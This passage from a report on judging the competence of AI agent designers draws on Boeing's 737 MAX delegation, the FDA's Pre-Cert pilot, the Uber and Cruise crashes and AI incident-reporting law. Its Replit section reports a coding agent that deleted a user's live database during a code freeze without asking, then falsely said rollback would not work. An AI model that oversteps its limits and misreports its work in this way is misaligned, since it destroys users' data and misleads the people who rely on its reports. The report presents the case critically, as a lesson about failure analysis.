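Much of the British method would work for the payment agent's lead designer. An assessor might record that the designer is competent to set payment limits and approval rules for agents that pay existing suppliers and run on one named model. The evidence could be a refund system the designer had built and their explanation of how they would change it if customers forged receipts. A colleague might have to review any rule about new suppliers, and the assessment could expire after six months or when the model changes. This record is more informative than a certificate in managing AI agents because it shows the limits of the designer's competence.

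HSE expects competent people to know the hazards and failures of the equipment they are responsible for. This is harder to expect of AI designers because, while engineers have studied valve and pressure sensor failures for decades, nobody knows all the ways a new AI model can fail when it comes out. The criteria for an AI designer would have to put more weight on finding unknown faults. An assessor could, for instance, give a candidate an unfamiliar agent and a day to make it misbehave.

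AI designers' roles also change faster than those of safety engineers. The British method assumes that an employer can divide a job into stable activities and write criteria for each. An AI designer may write an agent's instructions, choose its tools and connect it to a bank account in one afternoon, and do all three differently a year later. HSE tells employers to reconsider assessments when tools or working practices change, which, followed literally, would mean reassessing AI designers every few months. An employer could instead assess how well designers check a new model before giving it access to money, since that skill should last longer than knowledge of a particular model.

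IEC 61508 requires companies to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but it otherwise leaves security to other standards. Deception is a greater risk for a payment agent, which may receive a forged invoice any day, than for a pressure vessel's shutdown system. The agent's designers therefore need competence in security as well as safety, but HSE's list of example topics for competence criteria doesn't include security.

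The firm that wants to buy the payment agent could apply the principle on suppliers now. HSE says a buyer can include the supplier's staff in its own scheme, satisfy itself that the supplier has an effective scheme, or share the work with the supplier. It also advises buyers to audit the supplier's scheme where practicable and consider keeping copies of individual records. The maker could show the scheme and records without revealing any code. HSE's *Why is competence important?* advises companies that outsource safety work to keep enough expertise of their own to oversee it. A firm with nobody who understands AI agents would find it hard to tell whether a supplier had assessed its staff thoroughly or only filled in a form to win the contract.

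## Regulators who rely on a company's own engineers: Boeing and medical software

Under the British guidance, companies mostly assess their own engineers. US aviation law goes further. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it, and it lets the manufacturer's engineers do much of the approving. These engineers know the aircraft well, but the company they are judging pays their salaries. From 2017 to 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explored a related idea for medical software, that a good appraisal of a developer could replace part of the review of each product.

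### How the FAA delegates certification

A manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law allows the FAA to delegate that finding to qualified people outside the agency, which it has done for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes this practice to the FAA's limited staff and to the knowledge that manufacturers' engineers have of their own products. The agency delegated more as aircraft became more complex.

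The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, so its judgements about blame need some caution. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, and two other official reviews reached similar conclusions about how the FAA and Boeing shared information.

The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) changed how the agency chooses these engineers. Previously, the FAA appointed individuals, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, it authorises companies, and experienced companies pick their own engineers with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates, then officially called "authorized representatives". Boeing managers and advisers passed delegates' questions to the FAA, which wanted its specialists to receive fewer inquiries.

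A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't make the same decisions the FAA would. The engineer believed that this check no longer existed.

The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and to handle new or safety-critical ones itself. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the FAA originally delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

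The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, and there were more than 60 delegates for each engineer. The engineers also had certification work of their own, and some were new to the job.

The FAA planned to reduce its direct role further, from about 40% of certification resources to 15%, according to *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, 2019), a dissent that three unions of FAA staff first published in 2017. The agency would rely more on after-the-fact audits. The unions doubted that an audit months or years later would find an unsafe feature, and by then many of the aircraft could be carrying passengers.

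### The flight-control function on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

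The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots worked out how to stop it. The sensors sit on the outside of the aircraft, where birds and ground equipment can damage them. In FAA data since 2004, reporters found at least 216 records of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing's version of MCAS for a military tanker used two sensors.

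Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, so it didn't rate the fault as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. The chief project engineer who approved the change later told House committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long a test pilot had taken to respond to it in a simulator. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

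Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before moving to the MAX. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had the same fault the day before, but an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

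### What the delegates knew

Committee staff documented four cases in which Boeing delegates knew something important and, as far as the records show, did not tell the FAA.

| Period | What the delegates knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | One agreed to the plan |
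| 2015–2018 | A test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | At least four knew, and none reported it |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly during a flight | One raised it within Boeing |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | One accepted a plan to fix it in 2020 |

Boeing disputes the first case. Its lawyer told the committee that the 2013 team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the same record, the name was for internal use, and Boeing would describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to its speed trim system.

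Delegates had no specific duty to tell the FAA about the simulator result or their concerns about the design, so they didn't necessarily break a rule by keeping quiet. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing reviewed MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but identified no breach of the rules in its unfinished draft report. A delegate could therefore do the job as the FAA had defined it and still leave the agency unaware of a dangerous fault.

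### Was skill or independence missing?

At least one delegate had the skill to find the faults. In December 2015 this engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer noticed that repeated activations were making the aircraft oscillate and recommended looking into it. These were the two main weaknesses in both crashes, the first of which happened more than two years later.

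Colleagues gave wrong answers. One engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. Another did not think repeated activation was a safety issue, although he noted that a pilot could fight the system and leave the plane badly out of balance. Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had concluded that crews could manage the problem with familiar techniques. They may have honestly believed this, in which case part of the failure was poor judgement, and independent experts could have made the same mistake.

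An independent reviewer would have been more likely to ask for evidence that crews could cope, and Boeing already had a simulator result suggesting they could not. The delegate who asked the questions had only colleagues to answer them, and colleagues tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Boeing's review process allowed delegates to contact the FAA only to clarify a technical method for showing compliance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that this limit prevented delegates from freely raising concerns.

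The House committee staff argue that the FAA might have made different decisions if delegates had told it what they knew. That is plausible but not certain. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 change to MCAS because it affected their flight tests, but they did not tell other FAA offices. The agency's acting head said in 2019 that MCAS seemed to him to be a safety-critical system. Classifying it that way would have brought closer scrutiny, but the FAA had relied on Boeing's description of MCAS as a small change.

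The FAA also had competent engineers whom its managers did not always support. When Boeing was designing the 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container, according to a former colleague who testified to the committee. Managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who decided it was unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the aircraft and later required a container.

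The evidence suggests that the main weaknesses were the delegates' lack of independence and the FAA engineers' lack of information and authority. The FAA also had too few experienced people to find the problem without help. Better exams for the delegates would probably have made little difference.

### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of the roughly 520 who took part, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and four in five of those had encountered it more than once. In addition, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

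People who have felt pressure may be more likely to answer such a survey, so 39% could be too high for delegates as a whole. But 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people, or about one in seven of the 1,500 delegates even if none of the others had felt any pressure.

Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. That is good, but knowing how to report pressure doesn't help people much if they are afraid to do it.

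In a survey of the FAA's own safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One respondent said that meeting Boeing felt like going "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation took part in the survey.

### What Congress changed

Congress reformed the system in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code, anyone an aircraft designer has selected as a delegate since 1 January 2022 needs the FAA's approval. The FAA may let a company appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, but only if the company has a safety management system and has satisfied it that the provisional delegates will make reliable decisions.

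The law also made it illegal to interfere with delegates' duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Interference includes putting undue pressure on delegates or giving them work unrelated to certification. Federal law (*49 U.S.C. § 44736*) protects direct contact between delegates and FAA staff. Congress removed a requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions in a company's procedures manual.

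Approving delegates individually lets the FAA reject unqualified people, but the engineer who questioned MCAS was qualified. The protections for delegates' direct contact with the FAA and against interference address what went wrong more directly, although the company still pays the delegates.

An expert panel that Congress had ordered to study safety at Boeing reported in February 2024. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys, according to The Air Current. The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of how it managed its delegates had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not eliminated them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Managers could still affect a delegate's salary and furlough ranking.

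Some delegates told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024). The unit was also losing experienced people. Koenig (2024) reported that Boeing's safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused employees. An approved, qualified delegate might therefore still be unsure which procedure to follow.

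In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. A May 2024 law also requires companies to train their delegates regularly, including in how to report safety concerns.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years. That September it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations in 2023 and 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off on a 737 MAX that the delegate had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The ban on interference was already in effect and did not prevent this pressure. But the FAA learned of it and acted, which it could not do about the concerns of 2016.

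### Appraising a software company instead of each product

The FDA's problem was the speed of software development. It regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease, but its framework dates from 1976, when devices changed slowly. Developers now update such software often, including after selling it.

In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot to explore whether it could judge a company once and then review each of its products more lightly. Under the planned scheme, described in the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the agency would appraise the company, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and monitor the product in use.

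Nine organisations took part in the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) attributes the small number to a rule that federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they put identical questions to ten or more people or organisations.

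The FDA's appraisals covered 12 aspects of how a company works, including leadership, staff, risk management, testing, change control, and supplier management. FDA staff talked to software and security engineers, clinical specialists, and customer service and human resources staff. They visited some companies and met others remotely, and found the visits considerably more in-depth.

The agency also collected 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine categories:

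- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and how consistently people use the device
- regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work
- releases
- rollbacks, in which a company withdraws a new version and restores the old one
- services
- security

At a basic level of maturity, a company could show that it followed its written procedures. A more mature company could show that it monitored indicators related to safety, and the most mature could point to cases where an indicator had led it to improve a product or process. The FDA learned more from indicators that showed whether procedures worked over time than from reading the procedures. Regulators would probably also learn more from such indicators at AI companies, whose written safety procedures are easy to produce and hard to judge from the outside.

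### Why the FDA stopped

The pilot tested the idea in two ways. First, FDA staff returned to software they had already reviewed to see whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of the usual documents. They could work with either a short statement that the company had passed or a detailed account of the appraisal. Summaries with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

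Second, the FDA compared real reviews of new products with mock files based on appraisals and a shorter review. The comparison did not affect whether a product reached the market. It covered only products going through the route for new kinds of device, so few were available.

That route also caused a legal problem. When the FDA approves a new kind of device this way, it sets conditions that apply to every later device that is substantially equivalent. Conditions designed for a company in the pilot would therefore have applied to competitors that the FDA had never appraised. The agency could not legally require extra information from participants either. They volunteered a lot, but in such different forms that the FDA had difficulty developing a consistent method.

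In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and that Congress would have to change it. The FDA also found in the pilot that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, a limit that a new law would not remove. Such reviews were especially valuable for new or high-risk products. The agency could not yet say for which low-risk products an appraisal alone would be enough.

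Careful testing and control of changes may carry over from one product to the next, but an accurate heart monitor is little evidence that the same company's insulin software is accurate.

Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, complained that the FDA's report contained no real key findings. That is somewhat unfair, since the finding about product reviews is important, but the report's findings include no figures on how often the mock and real reviews agreed or whether companies with better appraisals made safer products.

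The first appraisals also had no fixed criteria, because the FDA was using them to learn what the criteria should be. As a result, they were not specific enough to support a decision about a product. The nine participants were volunteers, and companies that expect to do badly are less likely to volunteer. The pilot therefore can't show whether company appraisals work.

### Can a regulator do without the company's experts?

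Defenders of both schemes argue, with good evidence, that a regulator can't match the companies' expertise. The FAA had 24 engineers to oversee Boeing's 1,500 delegates, and the person who first questioned the single sensor worked for Boeing. The FDA needed companies' own specialists to explain how they developed and monitored their software. An agency that did all this work itself would have to hire many of the same people, probably for less pay.

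Defenders of delegation can also cite the safety record. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head pointed out that US airlines had recorded one passenger death in ten years and about 90 million flights. This shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but many of those aircraft were types the FAA had certified under the older system.

However, a regulator may not need to match the company's expertise. An FAA engineer could have asked how many sensors MCAS used, what would happen if one failed, and how long pilots took to respond in tests. Asking these questions takes some knowledge of aircraft, but much less than designing one. The answer to the last question would have contradicted the FAA's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

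Regulators have difficulty knowing which of thousands of features to ask about. The FAA intended to keep the risky decisions and delegate the rest, but it depended on Boeing to tell it which were risky. A company with a financial reason to call a change minor should not have the main say in how that change is classified. Regulators need enough engineers of their own to classify changes, and delegates need a way to reach those engineers without going through their own managers.

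The FDA's experience suggests dividing the work differently. An appraisal of the company could cover what its products have in common, such as how the company tests changes, while the regulator's specialists concentrate on what is specific to each product. That would save some effort, but the agency would still need people who can evaluate clinical evidence and security.

The firm buying the payment agent will never know as much about it as the maker does. It could still ask to speak to the engineers who tested the agent, without a manager present, and ask what worried them most and who decided it was acceptable. The firm should also ask for the worst test result, since a supplier may consider a bad result irrelevant, as Boeing did with its simulator test. The engineers may be reluctant to answer if they fear for their jobs, so the firm could ask the maker to promise in the contract not to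 penalise them. The firm would still need to test the agent's security, because appraising the maker can't show whether the agent would pay a forged invoice.

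## Failures and corrections on record: Uber, Cruise and Replit

A maker might not tell a buyer about its worst test result, as Boeing's delegates didn't tell the FAA about theirs. But when a system fails in public, outsiders can see how its makers deal with the failure. They can't tell from a clean record whether the designers would notice a fault, find its cause, repair it and tell the people affected.

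### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents to prevent others. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

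Uber had installed its own driving software in a Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, early enough for the car to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
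| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm for the operator; plan to slow down gradually |

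Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people who cross outside crosswalks.

Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited a second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. If it then could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking at that limit to reduce the impact. Braking at the limit from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached that force immediately.

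The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off while driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a track with a moving dummy.

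The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### What Uber could have noticed earlier

Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Uber's car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in another, and in the remaining two a passer-by vandalised a stationary Uber car. The fleet had also driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times. An outsider who saw only these figures would have found little to worry about.

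Other facts were more worrying, but a list of crashes would not have included them. Operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it, but its software did not account for that possibility. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained nine. But supervisors seldom checked video from the operator-facing cameras, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever reviewed footage of the operator in the crash. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.

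A safety manager might have connected these facts. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also responsible for assessing those risks, but had no experience in safety management.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and ordered an internal and an external review. When it resumed testing nine months later, the software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when that could only soften an impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car had two operators again, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set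 up a safety department, separate from the developers, whose managers had long experience in the field.

These changes match the causes closely, which is good evidence that somebody at Uber understood the crash. Uber also simulated the crash with its new software, which recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. But Uber ran that simulation itself, on a case its engineers had studied for months, so the result is little evidence about faults they had not yet found. Uber reported no extra false alarms after dropping the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 44 mph.

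The NTSB concluded cautiously that Uber's reforms had begun to address the problems. Uber expected to need until 2024 to put its full safety management system in place, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving group to Aurora, a competitor.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had its worst crash on 2 October 2023. A Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

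Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Exponent's analysis is an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the company's conduct, which Cruise (2024) published and filed with a California regulator. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and treated a frontal collision as a side collision. It responded to side collisions by pulling over, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

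Exponent thought a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either, but would have noticed the impact and remained stopped. Cruise redacted parts of the public version of the report as confidential business information, but readers can still follow the cause.

### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise's first meetings with officials that day.

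The staff at those meetings planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, without raising the dragging. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, the internet connection was poor, and the engineer paused the video at the impact and never resumed it. Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also left their meeting unaware that the car had moved again. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon and immediately asked about the second movement.

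A bad connection can't explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, and Cruise sent it the full video that afternoon, the same day it filed the first report. In its update a week later, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. A paralegal prepared both reports. He later told the law firm that he had not known about the dragging when he wrote the first one, and Cruise's procedures let him file the update without a lawyer's review. Cruise included the dragging only in a third report on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it. Cruise also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and it kept showing them a shortened video after staff had the full one.

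The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's omission of the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars for a software update that it said would have kept the car still.

### The law firm's findings and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Because Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, the firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them.

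Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000 and run a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if it kept to the terms for three years. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what any one employee intended. But Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, so the times, messages and documents in the firm's report deserve more weight than its opinion of the client's motives. Prosecutors counted the firm's investigation and its publication in Cruise's favour.

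NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). A California utilities regulator fined the company a further $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), more than the $75,000 Cruise had offered.

### Comparing the two disclosures

Uber gave the NTSB its recordings and a replay of the sensor data, so anyone can read what its software did second by second. Uber had less choice than Cruise, since somebody had died and the NTSB can subpoena records. Still, its account let outsiders check each correction against a cause.

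Cruise's engineers were in some ways quicker. By shortly after noon on the day after the crash, they had presented a detailed analysis of the dragging to senior managers. But that information did not reach the people who wrote to the regulators, much as Boeing's simulator result had not. An outsider judging those engineers by the company's reports would have judged them too harshly. The two companies' disclosures are good evidence about their management, but a client judging a particular designer would need to know what that person found and whom they told.

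### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it during a code freeze, when nobody should change the code. He had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025), but it deleted his live database without asking.

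The agent then generated a message that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, that describes rollbacks as covering database changes too, so the agent's message was wrong about Replit's own product.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. This explanation is very weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible reason for almost anything when a user asks for one, and this one had just given Lemkin false information about the rollback.

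Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days after Lemkin's public complaint. His post, reproduced by LatestLY, opens with "We saw Jason's post", so the company seems to have learned of the failure from its customer. Masad called the failure unacceptable and offered a refund. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he also said the company had backups. He announced three safeguards: automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

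Separating the databases is the most useful of the three fixes because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. It was also standard practice in software long before AI agents existed. Before Replit separated them, apparently only a plain-language instruction protected Lemkin's data, and like Knight Capital's trading limit, it was not enforced. A buyer can learn something about the agent's designers from this gap that hundreds of successful projects would not have revealed.

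### Reading a failure report

A buyer can put the same questions to any maker that reports a failure.

**Did the maker find the fault first?** When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. A buyer of the payment agent could ask for a list of its faults and who found each one. If customers found most of them, the maker probably isn't monitoring its agent well.

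A good explanation of a failure names a cause specific enough for a reader to predict other failures. Uber's software lost an object's history whenever its classification changed, so it would also have struggled with, for example, a person pushing a shopping trolley. "Human error" or "the model made a mistake" is too vague for that. Even if nobody can explain why a language model ignored an instruction, the maker can still explain why the instruction was the only safeguard.

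**Did anyone test the fix?** The maker should recreate the failure with the old version, run the same test on the new one, and then vary the conditions. An AI agent can respond differently to the same input, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the fix works. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes 60 reruns without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent now fails less than 5% of the time.

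**Did it happen again?** The same cause can produce a different accident, so the buyer should ask where else the maker looked for that cause. After its smaller loss in 2011, Knight didn't look beyond the system that had failed. Uber and Cruise offer little evidence on this question because neither had long to repeat its mistakes. Uber sold its self-driving group, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

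The best way to check whether a report is complete is to compare it with a record that its author did not write. Uber's operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity, and the streaming service's records showed a programme playing. A buyer should ask for the logs as well as the summary, and ask what the summary's author knew at the time.

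### The case against judging makers by their failures

A buyer who picks the maker with the fewest reported incidents could end up with the one that hides the most, because a company that logs every scratched bumper will look worse than one that logs only injuries. In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospitals and found that better-led nursing teams recorded more of them, probably because their nurses felt safer admitting mistakes.

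Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in US aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not use the reports against the people who filed them, except where there was an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, provided the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years.

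The protection covers individuals but not manufacturers. It doesn't cover accidents, so it would not have excused Cruise. Most such reports are voluntary, so their number doesn't measure how often a problem occurs, and a regulator still needs mandatory reports of serious accidents.

Companies can also write reports for show. Uber published a safety self-assessment in November 2018, as NHTSA encouraged developers to do. The NTSB found that only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, though 62 had permits to test in California, and that NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments. Replit's agent produced a fluent apology in moments, and a company could use an AI model to write a convincing account of any failure just as quickly. A buyer should therefore give little credit for tone or length, and more for what it can check, such as a log or a fix it can try to break.

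The best evidence comes from disasters, but a buyer can't wait for one. It could instead stage a small failure during the trial period. For example, it could put a duplicate invoice in the payment agent's queue. If the agent pays it, the buyer can see how long the maker takes to notice, what cause it gives and whether it mentions the fault without prompting.

### Who must report failures by law

As of December 2026, the main reporting duties in the United States and the European Union apply to makers of self-driving cars and developers of the most powerful AI models.

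| Who | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US: makers and operators of self-driving cars | Serious crashes, such as those with a death, a hospital-treated injury or an injured pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for many lesser crashes |
| California: developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
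| EU: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrections | Without undue delay |
| EU: providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU: makers of fully automated vehicles | Safety-critical events in service | Set by vehicle-approval rules |

Cruise had only one day to report under the deadline for serious crashes, which NHTSA relaxed in June 2025. The short deadline partly excuses Cruise's thin first report, but not its update, which added nothing. California's reporting duty began in January 2026, and New York will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027.

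The EU's duty to report serious incidents has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the harm. The duty for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions, will have little effect before December 2027 because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

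Replit's failure would probably not trigger any of these duties, and neither would a payment agent sending a firm's money to the wrong account, because nobody would be hurt and neither product fits the EU's high-risk categories well.

Outsiders may not see the reports that companies do file. California exempts its AI incident reports from public-records requests. When a requester asked the DMV for its files on the Cruise crash, the department found them but refused to release them because they were part of a licensing investigation, according to MuckRock's *Cruise incident*.

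The firm buying the payment agent can use the contract to require the maker to report any wrong or unexplained payment within a day, hand over the log, and later show how it tested the fix. The firm could also borrow from aviation by waiving penalties for faults that the maker reports promptly, while keeping them for faults that the firm discovers first.

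## Regulators' access to secret trading code in the United States and India

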